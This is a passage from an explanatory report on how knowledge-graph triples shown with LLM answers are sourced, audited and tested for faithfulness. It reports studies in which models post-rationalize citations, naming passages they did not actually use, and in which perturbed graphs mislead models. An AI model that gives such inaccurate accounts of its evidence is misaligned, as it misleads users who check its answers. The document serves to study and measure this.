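### GraphMERT's links to its source text

The GraphMERT system, which Belova and colleagues tested on diabetes papers, links every triple to a short passage from a paper's abstract. A helper language model first picks an entity in the passage and a relation that might apply to it. The GraphMERT model, a small one trained on the abstracts and on curated medical triples, then predicts 20 likely word pieces for the missing object, and the helper model combines some of them into a phrase. Finally, software measures how similar the triple is to the passage and discards it if the score is below 0.67. This step cut about 1.5 million candidates to 138,201.

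A user can therefore go from a triple to the text, and from there to the published paper. But GraphMERT predicts the object partly from what it learned across all the abstracts, so the linked text may not contain the fact. One passage in the paper introduces naringenin, a compound found in citrus fruit, as a possible treatment for fatty liver disease. The system produced (naringenin, is a, flavonoid) from this passage, which states that fact. It also produced a triple that associates fatty liver disease with obesity. That association is real, but the passage as printed doesn't mention obesity.

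GraphMERT's factuality score of 69.8% is the share of its triples that a language model, Qwen3-32B, judged to be supported by their source text. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted 79.7%. The judges also had to reject malformed triples, so not every rejected triple lacked support. Still, a reader who follows a link from a triple to its source can't assume that the text will support the fact.

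### Finding a missing source sentence

Some graphs record sources only loosely. In the system described in *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (Huang, Bu et al., 2025), each entity has a list of the documents that mention it, but a triple isn't linked to a specific passage. The system uses a method called triple context restoration to find a passage for a triple.

For a triple with head entity *h*, relation *r* and tail entity *t*, the software gathers all the documents listed for *h* or *t* and splits them into sentences. It writes the triple as a short text, "*h r t*". An embedding model then converts this text and every sentence into vectors, lists of numbers that tend to be similar when the texts have similar meanings. The software scores each sentence *s* by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the triple's:

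sim(*T*, *s*) = (**v**<sub>T</sub> · **v**<sub>s</sub>) / (‖**v**<sub>T</sub>‖ ‖**v**<sub>s</sub>‖)

Here **v**<sub>T</sub> is the vector for the triple's text and **v**<sub>s</sub> is the vector for the sentence. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The software attaches the highest-scoring sentence to the triple.

That sentence can easily be the wrong one. The trial report might also say, "We tested whether the drug reduces relapse." This closely matches the text "drug reduces relapse", so it could score higher than the sentence with the result and the age group, even though it reports no result. A sentence saying that the drug did *not* reduce relapse in people under 40 might also score well, because it shares most of the words. Because the software searches every document that mentions either entity, it may also pick a sentence from a document that had nothing to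 do with the triple.

The method always attaches the highest-scoring sentence, even if the score is low, and doesn't check whether the sentence supports the triple. Huang and colleagues report that their full system produced 29.1% more exactly correct answers, on average, than competing graph systems. But that system also goes back to the documents for missing facts, and its answer accuracy doesn't measure how often it attached the right sentence.

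Elliott and colleagues have some evidence that cosine scores barely change when qualifiers are left out. They had a language model turn extracted facts back into sentences, with and without the context field, and compared these with the originals. The median similarity was 0.908 with the context and 0.905 without it. Perhaps the context fields contained little of value, but a checker can't rely on a high score to show that a condition is present. It is much safer to store the passage during extraction, when the software can still identify the text it is processing.

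### When a source contradicts itself

A precise link can reveal a mistake in the source. Suppose a paper gives a value as 1.77 in its abstract and 1.78 in a table, and the software extracts both. If the graph cites only the paper as a whole, a checker who finds one of the numbers may conclude that the software misread the other. If it cites the abstract and the table, the checker can see that the software copied both numbers correctly and the paper is inconsistent.

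*Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* describes a paper that gave a brain scanner's magnetic field strength as both 3 tesla and 2.89 tesla. Human annotators had recorded 3, while the model gave the more precise value, 2.89. The researchers first counted this as a mismatch.

### Searching for contradictions and impossible values

An auditor can look for errors before a user questions an answer. Because triples are easy to search, one query can list every person with two birthplaces, every person whose recorded death date is before their birth date, or every percentage above 100 in a field where that makes no sense.

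A dropped qualifier can also create an apparent contradiction. A graph might contain both (drug, reduces, relapse) and (drug, does not reduce, relapse) because the first triple came from a trial in people over 60 and the second from a trial in people under 40. The auditor should then go back to both passages and restore the age groups rather than delete either triple.

Some contradictions are real disagreements between sources. *Knowledge integration and decision support for accelerated discovery of antibiotic resistance genes* reports 236 sets of conflicting facts from two sources about whether particular genes confer resistance to antibiotics. Both sources used the same experimental setup. An algorithm estimated how trustworthy each source was and chose the more believable fact in each set, and the researchers then tested the choices in the laboratory.

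The algorithm's accuracy was 94.07%, but its precision was only 33.3%. Together with the other reported scores, these figures imply that it declared 21 of the 236 pairs resistant, and that seven of these were. It missed no true case. However, answering "not resistant" for every pair would have been more accurate, at 97%. The algorithm was useful for choosing which pairs to test, but an auditor would need further evidence to settle a contradiction.

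Rules specific to a field can catch less obvious errors. *Large Language Model and Knowledge Graph-Driven AJCC Staging of Prostate Cancer* describes a graph of facts that a language model extracted from pathology reports. Rule checks found inconsistencies in 5 of 150 cases. In two, the recorded stage meant the cancer had grown beyond the prostate, but the graph also recorded that it had not. The model had missed the technical terms that the reports used for this growth. In another, the model had misread a table in which an "X" marked the correct grade.

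Rules can also limit what kinds of things a relation may connect. Belova and colleagues tested a general-purpose model that produced the triple (diabetes, has finding site, urban area). In medical vocabularies, a finding site is a part of the body, so a rule requiring a body part there would catch this error.

But these checks catch only triples that break a rule. If the model had also recorded too low a stage for the two prostate cancers whose spread it missed, the two errors would have been consistent with each other and passed the checks.

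### Entities that software should not have merged

Merging errors need a separate audit because one bad merge affects every triple about both entities. If software merges two men named James Tuchet, each triple still matches a sentence about someone with that name, so a checker who compares triples with their sources one at a time may approve them all.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, also studied the opposite error, in which software fails to merge duplicates. Many systems merge names only when their spelling matches, so "LLMs" and "Large Language Models" remain separate. Zheng and colleagues instead merged entities whose vectors were similar enough, and they removed triples that a language model judged to be wrong. Together, these steps cut the graphs' entities and relations by about 40% and improved the answers of four question-answering systems.

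Answers can improve even if some entities were merged wrongly. To save time, a system can compare only entities that share a neighbor in the graph. The paper gives the example of "Large Language Models" and "Pretrained Language Models", which probably mean the same thing and might both run on the same kind of chip. But a pretrained model can be small, so merging these two entities would attach facts about large models to small ones.

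When the software merges entities directly, it also deletes any triple that would connect the merged entity to itself. This tidies the graph but can hide a bad merge. A triple in which James Tuchet succeeds himself is a clear sign that the software has merged two people, but an auditor can't search for it once it has been deleted. Two birth dates or a 150-year career would be signs of the same problem.

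Zheng and colleagues also tested a method that keeps both entities and adds a triple marking them as synonyms. Direct merging often led to better answers, but a synonym triple is much easier to inspect and undo. A recorded synonym can also help users check an answer. Sapidis, Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas describe a system that was asked whether EU law protects the freshwater sculpin, a fish. It found a document stating that *Cottus gobio* is protected and a row in a fish database that lists "freshwater sculpin" as another name for *Cottus gobio*. A reader can then check both the legal claim and the match between the names.

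### Estimating the error rate from a sample

Searches and rules find only the kinds of errors that someone thought to look for. An auditor can estimate how many triples are wrong overall by having people compare a random sample of them with their sources.

Suppose they check 400 triples and find 20 errors, a rate of 5%. The usual 95% interval for a sample of *n* triples with error rate *p* is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.05 ± 0.021,

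or about 2.9% to 7.1%. If the auditor drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true error rate. In a graph of 100,000 triples, this interval corresponds to between 2,900 and 7,100 wrong ones. Making it half as wide would take four times as many checks.

The calculation works only if the sample is random. In their first review, Jacobson and colleagues started with facts that the software had flagged as doubtful, so the error rate they found doesn't apply to the whole collection. After they changed the model's instructions, one of them reviewed a new random sample of 59 facts and found that 56 were correct and had a sound citation. This is also an error rate of about 5%, but with so few facts, a 95% interval suited to small samples runs from about 2% to 14%.

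An average can also hide errors concentrated in one group of triples. If all 20 errors were among the 40 sampled triples with one particular relation, half of those triples would be wrong and the other 360 in the sample would have no errors. The auditor should count errors separately for each relation, type of document and extraction model, and sample more triples from any group that has only a few in the sample.

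The checkers also need to know whether a dropped qualifier counts as an error. If it doesn't, (drug, reduces, relapse) will pass, and the audit will miss the problem that misled the user in the drug example.

### Language models as judges

People can check 400 triples, but checking 100,000 would take far too long, so developers often have a language model judge the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this by having five experts and four models score 249 triples using the same instructions. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts most often, giving the same score 81% of the time. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 because it did best on these triples, so its agreement on new ones may be slightly lower.

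A judge with high agreement can still miss errors, especially if most triples are right. Jacobson and colleagues used the same model to extract facts and to judge whether the stored passages supported them. It flagged only 32 of the 69 facts with wrong values, missing more than half, and wrongly flagged 30 of the 224 correct facts (13%).

In a fairly accurate graph, most of the triples flagged at those rates would be correct. If 50 of 1,000 triples were wrong, the judge would flag about 23 of them, along with about 127 of the 950 correct ones. People who reviewed the 150 flagged triples would find almost half the errors with much less work than checking all 1,000. But if software deleted the flagged triples automatically, it would remove more than five correct facts for each wrong one.

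Judges can also disagree widely. Belova and colleagues had two models assess triples from a medical vocabulary. Qwen3-32B accepted 53.4% as valid and rejected 34.7%, while a Gemini 2.0 model accepted 82.5% and rejected 1.1%. They marked most of the rest "maybe". Specialists had curated the vocabulary, so many of Qwen's rejections were probably mistakes. Newer models may well be better judges, but auditors should still compare a judge's verdicts with people's on a random sample from their own graph before relying on them.

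### Finding what is missing

None of these checks on existing triples can measure omissions. A sample of 400 triples contains only triples that the software extracted, so a graph could have an error rate of zero and still lack most of the facts in its sources.

To estimate how many facts the graph is missing, people have to read randomly chosen passages from the sources, list the facts in each one, and look for those facts in the graph. If they list 200 facts from 50 passages and find 150 of them, the estimated recall is 75%. Software may miss several facts in the same passage for the same reason, such as a table it can't read, so the confidence interval should be based on how much the results vary between passages. Treating the 200 facts as independent would usually make the interval too narrow.

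The passages should come from the complete documents, because the extractor may not have received all the text. Jacobson and colleagues' system reads a paper's title, abstract and figure captions, plus one 3,000-character section about the experiment. When it marked a fact as absent, reviewers agreed in 18 of 19 cases. But they checked only the text the system had read, so the fact could still have been elsewhere in the paper.

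Quality checks cause some omissions. The software behind the climate science graph removed 14,503 candidate triples before they entered the graph. Of these, 71.2% were correct statements that didn't fit the permitted types of entities and relations. For another 5.8%, the software couldn't find the supporting passage in the source. A validator model rejected the rest, including some it couldn't confirm. A log of rejected triples and the reasons would let an auditor find these omissions without rereading the papers.

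Another test for omissions takes less work and uses questions with known answers. Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, measured how often the answer could be reached from the entities in a question by following a limited number of triples. If there is no path, something the question needs is probably missing. But a path can also run through wrong or irrelevant triples, and the test can't reveal missing facts that none of the questions ask about.

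## Whether the answer depends on the facts shown

Even a graph with no wrong or missing triples doesn't show how a model reached its answer. As with the answer "Berlin" in the first section, the model may have already known the fact and not used the triple beside it. Researchers test for this by changing the model's input and checking whether the answer changes.

### Three designs

Systems that show triples differ in what they give the model before it writes the answer, and users usually can't tell from the screen which design a system uses.

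In a triples-only system, the model receives only the question and some triples, but its answer can come from the triples or from what it learned in training. A developer can instruct the model to use only the triples, but the instruction doesn't erase that knowledge. If the triples come from an unpublished company report, the model learned little about their contents in training, so a correct answer probably came from the triples.

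In a triples-and-text system, the model also receives the passages that the triples came from, so the answer has three possible sources. In the drug example, the model could read the age limit in the report and tell the 30-year-old that the trial didn't cover people of that age. That answer would be better than one based only on the triple (drug, reduces, relapse). But if the screen shows only the triple, the user can't see the basis for the most important part of the answer.

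In the third design, the model writes its answer, from memory or from passages, and software then searches a graph for matching triples. These triples can't have influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues call citations added this way unfaithful by design. They include systems in which the model read some documents before answering but a separate search supplied the citations. Software could also extract the triples from the answer itself, but then they would agree with it even if it were false.

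Many systems ask the model to cite its evidence as it writes. For example, a model in a triples-only or triples-and-text system might print the number of a triple after each sentence. Such a citation can reflect what the model used, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

### Scrambled graphs

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether two models depended on a knowledge graph to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One part of each model turned the question's text into a vector, and another did the same for the relevant part of ConceptNet, a graph of commonsense facts. The researchers trained the models with the intact graph, then altered the whole graph in five ways without retraining them. The table shows the accuracy of one of the models, MHGRN, on two sets of questions.

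| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (a separate text-only model) | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Intact | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped between triples | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Relations replaced with implausible ones | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Triples connected to the wrong entities | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but 10 triples deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.5% | 67.7% |

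On OpenBookQA, the model did about as well with 10 triples as with the whole graph, so its answers can hardly have depended on the graph's facts. When the researchers replaced the graph's vector with zeros, the model still reached 66.4% accuracy and kept most of its lead over the text-only model. The lead probably came from some other difference between the two models.

The CommonsenseQA results are less striking than the paper's abstract suggests. All four simple kinds of damage eliminated the graph's benefit on this dataset. Damage chosen by the trained program preserved about half of it, but Raman and colleagues had rewarded that program for finding damage that didn't hurt accuracy. The models' answers to these questions did depend on the graph, though not always on the parts a person would consider meaningful.

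The path through the graph that these models weighted most also served as an explanation of their answers. For a question about a man who wanted his cards to be more personal than printed ones, the path in the intact graph was (print, antonym, handwritten). In the scrambled graph it was (print, not desires, handwritten), which makes no sense, but the model still answered correctly.

Three people rated paths like these on a scale from 0 to 1. With the intact graph, readability averaged about 0.36 on both sets of questions, but relevance to the question and answer averaged only 0.08 on one set and 0.11 on the other. With the scrambled graph, relevance was about the same, at 0.12 and 0.10. The raters agreed only slightly, and they saw a path for every answer choice, including the wrong ones, which may explain some of the low scores.

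Current language models read triples as text instead of compressing a graph into a vector, so these figures don't apply to them. The method can still be used on them, and a recent study used a more careful version.

### Swapping a graph for its opposite

A scrambled graph may contain nonsense that a model can reasonably ignore. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs (2026) avoided this problem in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* by replacing a correct graph with another valid one that led to the opposite answer.

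Their questions come from a test of causal deduction. Each describes a closed system of variables, such as A, B and C, and lists which are correlated and which are independent. The model must decide whether a hypothesis, such as that A causes C, follows from this premise. Usually several causal graphs fit the same statistics, and the hypothesis counts as true only if it holds in all of them. A summary graph shows what these graphs have in common. An arrow from A to C means A causes C in all of them, much like a triple (A, causes, C), while a line without an arrowhead means the direction is undetermined.

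The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B the correct summary graph for 192 questions and recorded its answers. They then swapped in a graph under which the hypothesis had the opposite truth value. As a control, they kept the correct graph but listed its contents in a different order.

| What the model received | Answers changed by the opposite graph | Answers changed by reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and hypothesis | 90.1% | 1.0% |
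| Graph, hypothesis and original premise | 28.1% | 3.1% |

When the model was given only the graph, replacing the correct graph with the opposite one changed 173 of its 192 answers. The other reported scores imply that seven of the remaining 19 answers had been wrong with the correct graph, so they already matched the opposite one. The model therefore failed to follow the new graph in only 12 cases.

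When the model could also read the premise, which the new graph contradicted, it usually kept its original answer. Sun and colleagues analyzed this condition after the fact, using an earlier run, so its 28.1% figure is more tentative than the 90.1%.

This suggests that answers mostly follow the triples in a triples-only system, but often follow the text in a triples-and-text system when the two conflict. A wrong triple could then appear beside a correct answer that came from the text. Using the text instead of a wrong graph improves accuracy, but it would mislead a user who studies the graph to understand the answer. In a system that adds triples after answering, swapping them would not change any answers.

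The swap shows only whether the model follows the graph or the text when the two conflict, so the 28.1% is not the share of answers that the graph determines in ordinary use. Normally the graph and the text agree, and the model might then rely mainly on the graph because it is easier to read.

Parametric knowledge is also of little use in this task. A model can't have learned in training whether A causes C, because the letters mean something different in each question. If a triple gave Munich as the capital of Germany, a model might well answer Berlin anyway. The 90.1% may therefore be too high for questions about well-known facts, and we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

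Developers could make answers depend on the triples by withholding the text, but this may reduce accuracy. In the causal task, accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 94.8% when the model used its own graph without the premise. Sun and colleagues also tested questions about family relationships in short stories. Two versions of GPT-5.6 answered 69% and 68% correctly from the story, but each answered only 34% correctly from a correct graph of the relationships. In the RAG comparison by Han and colleagues, answers from triples alone were also much worse than answers from passages.

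### Citations that move

The best measurements of post-rationalization concern citations to passages, not triples. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for RAG. They gave it questions with five passages each and recorded which passages it cited. They then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. The phrase on its own adds no information, so a model that cites the passage it used should not cite the altered one.

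When the same statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if that passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had earlier cited it for something else, and 12% if it was a random passage. The paper's abstract reports that models post-rationalize up to 57% of citations. That figure is the highest of the three rates after tampering, and doesn't measure the share of citations in ordinary answers that are unfaithful.

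Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

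They also added a control without the planted phrase, and calculated

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | phrase planted) − P(model cites the passage | no phrase planted).

For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited before, the rates were 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, which all use questions about Wikipedia articles, and 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web text. The control rate here is zero almost by definition, because removing the phrase restores the original input, and the model had already cited something else for that input.

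The control matters much more for passages that the model had cited for another sentence. If any citation of the altered passage counts, the raw rates are 79% to 90%, but the rate without the planted phrase is 100% because the researchers chose passages that the model had cited. When they counted only citations attached to the copied claim, the attributable rates were between 10.6% and 19.7%.

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None post-rationalized significantly less than the original model. R-Search post-rationalized more often on RAGTruth, at 5.9% compared with 2.9% for the original model. The study would probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points, but could easily have missed a smaller one. The lack of improvement makes sense because the agents were rewarded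 for correct answers whether or not they cited the right passage. However, the agents had to answer from five fixed passages, and they might cite differently when they run their own searches.

Neither study shows that the answers came from memory. In the Joker case, the model may have read the passage about Ledger both times and chosen its citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the planted phrase puts the words of the claim into the altered passage, so a model could cite it simply because it was told to answer from the passages. Still, if four added words can change which passage a model cites, the citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

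Triples may be even more vulnerable to this, because they contain little except words that the answer is likely to repeat. A direct test would add a decoy such as (Heath Ledger, spoke about, the Joker) to the triples given to the model and check whether the citation moves to it. Neither study ran this test.

### Labels for where a claim came from

Some graph-based systems label the source of each claim in an answer. In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning and label each step as taken from the graph or inferred by the model.

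To test the tags, the researchers removed them from the answers to 300 questions and had a language model judge whether the graph paths supplied for each question supported each claim. By its judgments, the paths supported 1,414 of the 1,745 claims tagged as coming from the graph (81.0%) and 212 of the 814 tagged as inferred (26.0%). The tags are therefore informative, but nearly one in five claims tagged as coming from the graph lacked support in the paths.

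This tests whether the facts shown support the answer, not whether the answer depends on them. The model could recall a fact from its training, match it to the graph, and tag it as coming from there. The way Wu and colleagues made the training examples might encourage this. They gave a larger model the question, the correct answer and some possibly useful paths, and asked it to write the reasoning. The smaller model thus learned to imitate explanations that were written with the correct answer already provided.

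Comparing accuracy with and without the graph gives some idea of how often the model needed it. On WebQSP, a set of fairly simple questions, the model got 87.1% right with the graph and 76.6% without it. It must therefore have got at least 63.7% right both with and without it (87.1 + 76.6 − 100). So of the questions it got right with the graph, it also got at least 73% right without it. On CWQ, which has harder questions, the scores were 65.6% and 56.5%, and the same calculation gives at least 34%.

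The model searches the graph by predicting sequences of relations to follow. For 11.5% of WebQSP questions and 32.7% of CWQ questions, none of its top three predictions matched a path in the part of the graph it was searching, so it had no facts from the graph on which to base an answer.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, score the route by which a system reached its answer. An answer gets a weight *w* of 1 if it came entirely from a query over the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplied candidates and a language model chose among them from its own knowledge, and 0 if the model answered from memory. The Knowledge Grounded Rate is the average over *N* questions:

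KGR = (1/*N*) × Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>

Suppose a user asks which American directors have worked with winners of the Oscar for best actor. A system may find the directors in the graph but rely on the model's memory for their nationality. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the model wrongly identifies Tom Hooper, who is British, as American. That answer would get a weight of 0.5. On CWQ with GPT-4.1-mini, Think-on-Graph had a rate of 30.3%. The researchers' own system, which also looks up conditions such as nationality in the graph, reached 69.1%.

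An answer with a weight of 1 depends on the graph, because software reads it from the result of a query. A language model still chooses which relations the query follows, but it can't add a director who isn't in the result. This is the strictest kind of triples-only system. For the other answers, the rate is based on how the system was supposed to reach them, and nobody altered the graph to check whether it did.

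An average rate of 50% could mean that half the answers came entirely from the graph and half from memory, or that every answer mixed the two. Liu and colleagues multiply the rate by the answers' F1 score to measure faithful accuracy, but the product doesn't show whether the answers that came from the graph were the correct ones. A model can also answer correctly without the graph. GPT-4.1-mini, given no graph, had a KGR of zero and still reached an F1 of 47.7% on WebQSP.

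### Contaminated graphs

*Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces OKGQA, a test built from open-ended questions about people and events in DBpedia, a graph based on Wikipedia. The questions call for a paragraph, such as an account of why Nixon resigned. Software splits each answer into single claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 55.3% of GPT-4o's claims when the model had no outside information and 72.5% when it received triples from the graph.

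The researchers then damaged a growing share of the graph, using the four simple methods from the 2020 study. They compared three ways of selecting facts: separate triples, paths, and connected pieces of the graph. When they had altered about half of the graph, answers based on separate triples or paths became less accurate than those of a model that reasoned step by step without a graph. Answers based on connected pieces lost less accuracy.

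If a model's score stays stable when some triples are damaged, the model may be using the sound triples and rejecting the damaged ones, or it may be ignoring the graph and answering mostly from memory. Either may be fine for a developer who cares only about accuracy, but if the model ignores the graph, the displayed triples are useless to someone checking an answer against them.

If a model scores lower with a contaminated graph than with no graph, the wrong triples must have influenced its answers, because it would have done better from memory alone. The systems that coped worst with contamination therefore provide the clearest evidence that answers depended on the facts shown. The connected pieces may have done better because they contained more correct triples to outweigh the wrong ones, but the scores alone don't rule out that the model ignored the triples.

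Random damage also misses many of the facts that matter. If an answer needs one particular triple and the researchers alter half of the triples at random, that triple stays intact half the time, so the answer may stay the same even if it depends on the graph. To tell whether an answer withstands damage to the graph or doesn't depend on the graph at all, researchers would have to alter the triples that the answer seems to need and compare the result with an answer written without the graph.

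### Deleting one triple at a time

Scrambling a whole graph can show that a system uses it in general, but a user wants to know whether one particular answer depends on it. Removal tests address this. *XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Deutsche Bank, describes a system that deletes one part of the retrieved graph, has the model answer again, and measures how much the answer changed. An earlier system, KGRAG-Ex, also deletes entities, triples or whole paths, but according to Li and colleagues it has no procedure for evaluating its explanations.

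For an original answer *a*<sub>0</sub> and the answer *a*<sub>p</sub> that the model writes after the deletion of part *p*, the importance of *p* is

Imp(*p*) = 1 − sim(*a*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>p</sub>),

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two answers' vectors. XGRAG can delete a single triple, or an entity together with every triple that mentions it. It can also replace an entity's name with a synonym, to see whether the answer depends on the wording.

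Each deletion requires a new answer. After software removes the less relevant parts, the graphs in OKGQA contain an average of 48 entities and 152 triples. Testing every entity and triple in such a graph would take 200 extra answers, or about 17 minutes if the system produced them one at a time at five seconds each. An auditor could do this for a sample of questions, but few users would wait that long. Li and colleagues chose a lightweight retrieval system to reduce computation.

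The XGRAG paper reports that XGRAG's explanations scored 14.81% higher on F1 than those of RAG-Ex, which deletes pieces of text. Calculating F1 requires a list of the parts that really mattered, and the paper made this list by selecting the parts of the graph closest in meaning to the answer. In its example from a children's story, the answer is "They set off to wash clothes", so (Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle, has occupation, washerwoman) goes on the list. The result shows that XGRAG tends to pick out triples that resemble the answer, but not whether the model used them.

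A fairer test would use invented facts that no model could have learned in training. Researchers could then make sure only one triple contained the answer and check whether the removal test identified it.

The formula can also miss a reversed answer, because answers with opposite meanings can have similar vectors if they share most of their words. If deleting a triple changed the answer from "The drug reduces relapse" to "The drug does not reduce relapse", that triple might still get a low score. The log-probability measure from the first section avoids this problem, but it requires the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

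Answers can also vary between runs when nothing has changed, so the test needs a control, as in the planting experiment. The model should answer several times from the intact graph, and only changes larger than this normal variation should count. Deleting a triple also may not remove the fact. In XGRAG, entities also have written descriptions, which could repeat what the triple stated.

### When two triples say the same thing

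Removal tests have a more basic problem with redundant facts. Suppose the drug trial's report states its main result in the abstract and again in the conclusion, and the extractor produces two triples:

- *t*<sub>1</sub>: (drug, reduces, relapse)
- *t*<sub>2</sub>: (drug, lowers, relapse rate)

A user asks whether the drug reduces relapse. The drug is too new to appear in the model's training data, so the model needs at least one of the triples to answer. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column uses natural logarithms.

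| Triples the model receives | Probability of "yes" | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> | 0.95 | – |
| *t*<sub>2</sub> only | 0.95 | 0 |
| *t*<sub>1</sub> only | 0.95 | 0 |
| neither | 0.02 | 3.86 |

Deleting both triples makes a "yes" very unlikely, but deleting only one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the fact. Both triples therefore get a score of zero, and an auditor who deletes one at a time would conclude that the answer depends on neither.

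XGRAG would also give both triples a zero. It then divides every score by the highest one for that question, so the part with the highest score always gets a 1, even if deleting it barely changes the answer. Suppose a third triple names the city where the trial took place, and deleting it changes the answer from "Yes, the drug reduces relapse" to "Yes, it reduces relapse". If the two answers have a similarity of 0.97, the triple's score is 0.03. If that is the highest score, it becomes 1, and XGRAG would present the city as the most important fact behind the answer.

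XGRAG merges entities with similar names before deleting anything, and it might merge "relapse" with "relapse rate". But the two triples would still have different relations, "reduces" and "lowers", so deleting one would leave the other in place.

An auditor could delete triples in pairs, but a graph with 152 triples has 11,476 pairs, and deleting two triples would still leave a copy of any fact that appears three times. Grouping triples with the same meaning and deleting each group together takes fewer tests. This works only if the software recognizes which triples mean the same thing, which is harder when one fact follows from several others.

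Another option is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It adds the triples one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score when added. If *t*<sub>1</sub> comes first, it raises the log-probability by 3.86 and *t*<sub>2</sub> adds nothing, and the reverse happens if *t*<sub>2</sub> comes first. Each triple therefore gets (3.86 + 0) / 2 = 1.93. An exact calculation requires an answer for every subset, or 1,024 answers for ten triples, so in practice the software would have to estimate the values from a random sample of subsets.

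Shapley values also hide a difference that matters for corrections. Consider a question that needs two linked facts, such as the one about the Phillie Phanatic and the stadium, and suppose the model can't answer it without both triples. If the probabilities are again 0.95 with both triples and 0.02 otherwise, each triple again gets 1.93:

| | Either triple is enough | Both triples are needed |
|---|---|---|
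| Score when deleted alone | 0 | 3.86 |
| Gain when supplied alone | 3.86 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.93 | 1.93 |

An auditor who finds a mistake needs to know whether the answer depends on both triples or whether either is enough. If both are needed, correcting the wrong one should change the answer. If either is enough and both contain the same mistake, correcting only one may leave the wrong answer in place or give the model two contradictory triples. The auditor can find out which case applies by deleting one triple at a time, then supplying each on its own.

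Parametric knowledge acts as another copy of the fact, but one that nobody can delete. If the drug were well known, the model might answer "yes" even without *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, and every removal score would be zero. The auditor could then replace both triples with (drug, does not reduce, relapse), as in the Nokia Bell Labs experiment. If the answer changed to "no", that would show that the triples can override the model's memory, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether the triples or the memory had produced the original "yes".

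## Checking an answer fact by fact with software

Developers can also use software to break a model's finished answer into triples and look for each one in the source documents or in a knowledge graph they trust. This tests whether the evidence supports the answer, even if the model didn't use it.

Suppose an assistant answers that a drug reduces relapse, causes no liver damage and costs less than its rivals. The software extracts a triple for each claim and compares it with the trial report. The report shows that relapses fell, which supports the first claim, but it also lists two cases of liver damage, which contradict the second. It doesn't mention prices, so the software labels the third claim "not found". That claim might still be true, but the user now knows to look for evidence elsewhere.

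### TripleCheck

*TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a system of this kind from the drug company Novo Nordisk. It takes an answer from any RAG system, along with the retrieved passages, and labels the claims without changing the answer.

GPT-4.1 first breaks the answer into triples, while a separate program searches the answer for biomedical entities and for relations from a fixed list. The software merges the results, spells out abbreviations and links the names to entries in the company's knowledge graph. For example, a sentence about vitamin B12 becomes two triples, (vitamin B12 deficiency, increases, homocysteine levels) and (homocysteine, is a risk factor for, heart disease).

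The software then extracts triples from the retrieved passages in the same way. If one of them is identical to a triple from the answer, that claim counts as supported. Otherwise, a language model uses the passages to classify the claim as supported, contradicted or neither.

TripleCheck also looks for each triple in the knowledge graph, which other software built from papers, patents, clinical trials and other sources. If the graph has no matching triple, TripleCheck fetches documents that mention both entities and has a language model judge those. The two checks together produce one of four labels:

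| | Graph supports the claim | Graph doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages support the claim** | fully supported | supported by context only |
| **Passages don't support it** | supported by graph only | unsupported |

A separate warning appears if the passages or the graph contradict the claim.

The shortcut for identical triples can hide an error. Suppose an answer states that a drug reduces relapse in adults over 30, but the source gives the age as over 60. If the extractor drops the age from both, each sentence becomes (drug, reduces, relapse). The triples match, so the software marks the claim as supported without having a model compare the sentences.

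One of the paper's examples loses conditions in this way. The original claim is that a particular leukemia-associated protein represses another protein, RhoA, in response to the activation of a third, SRC. The extracted triple is (Rho guanine nucleotide exchange factor, inhibits, RhoA), which names a whole family of proteins instead of the particular one and leaves out SRC. Another triple mentions SRC, but no triple connects it to the effect on RhoA.

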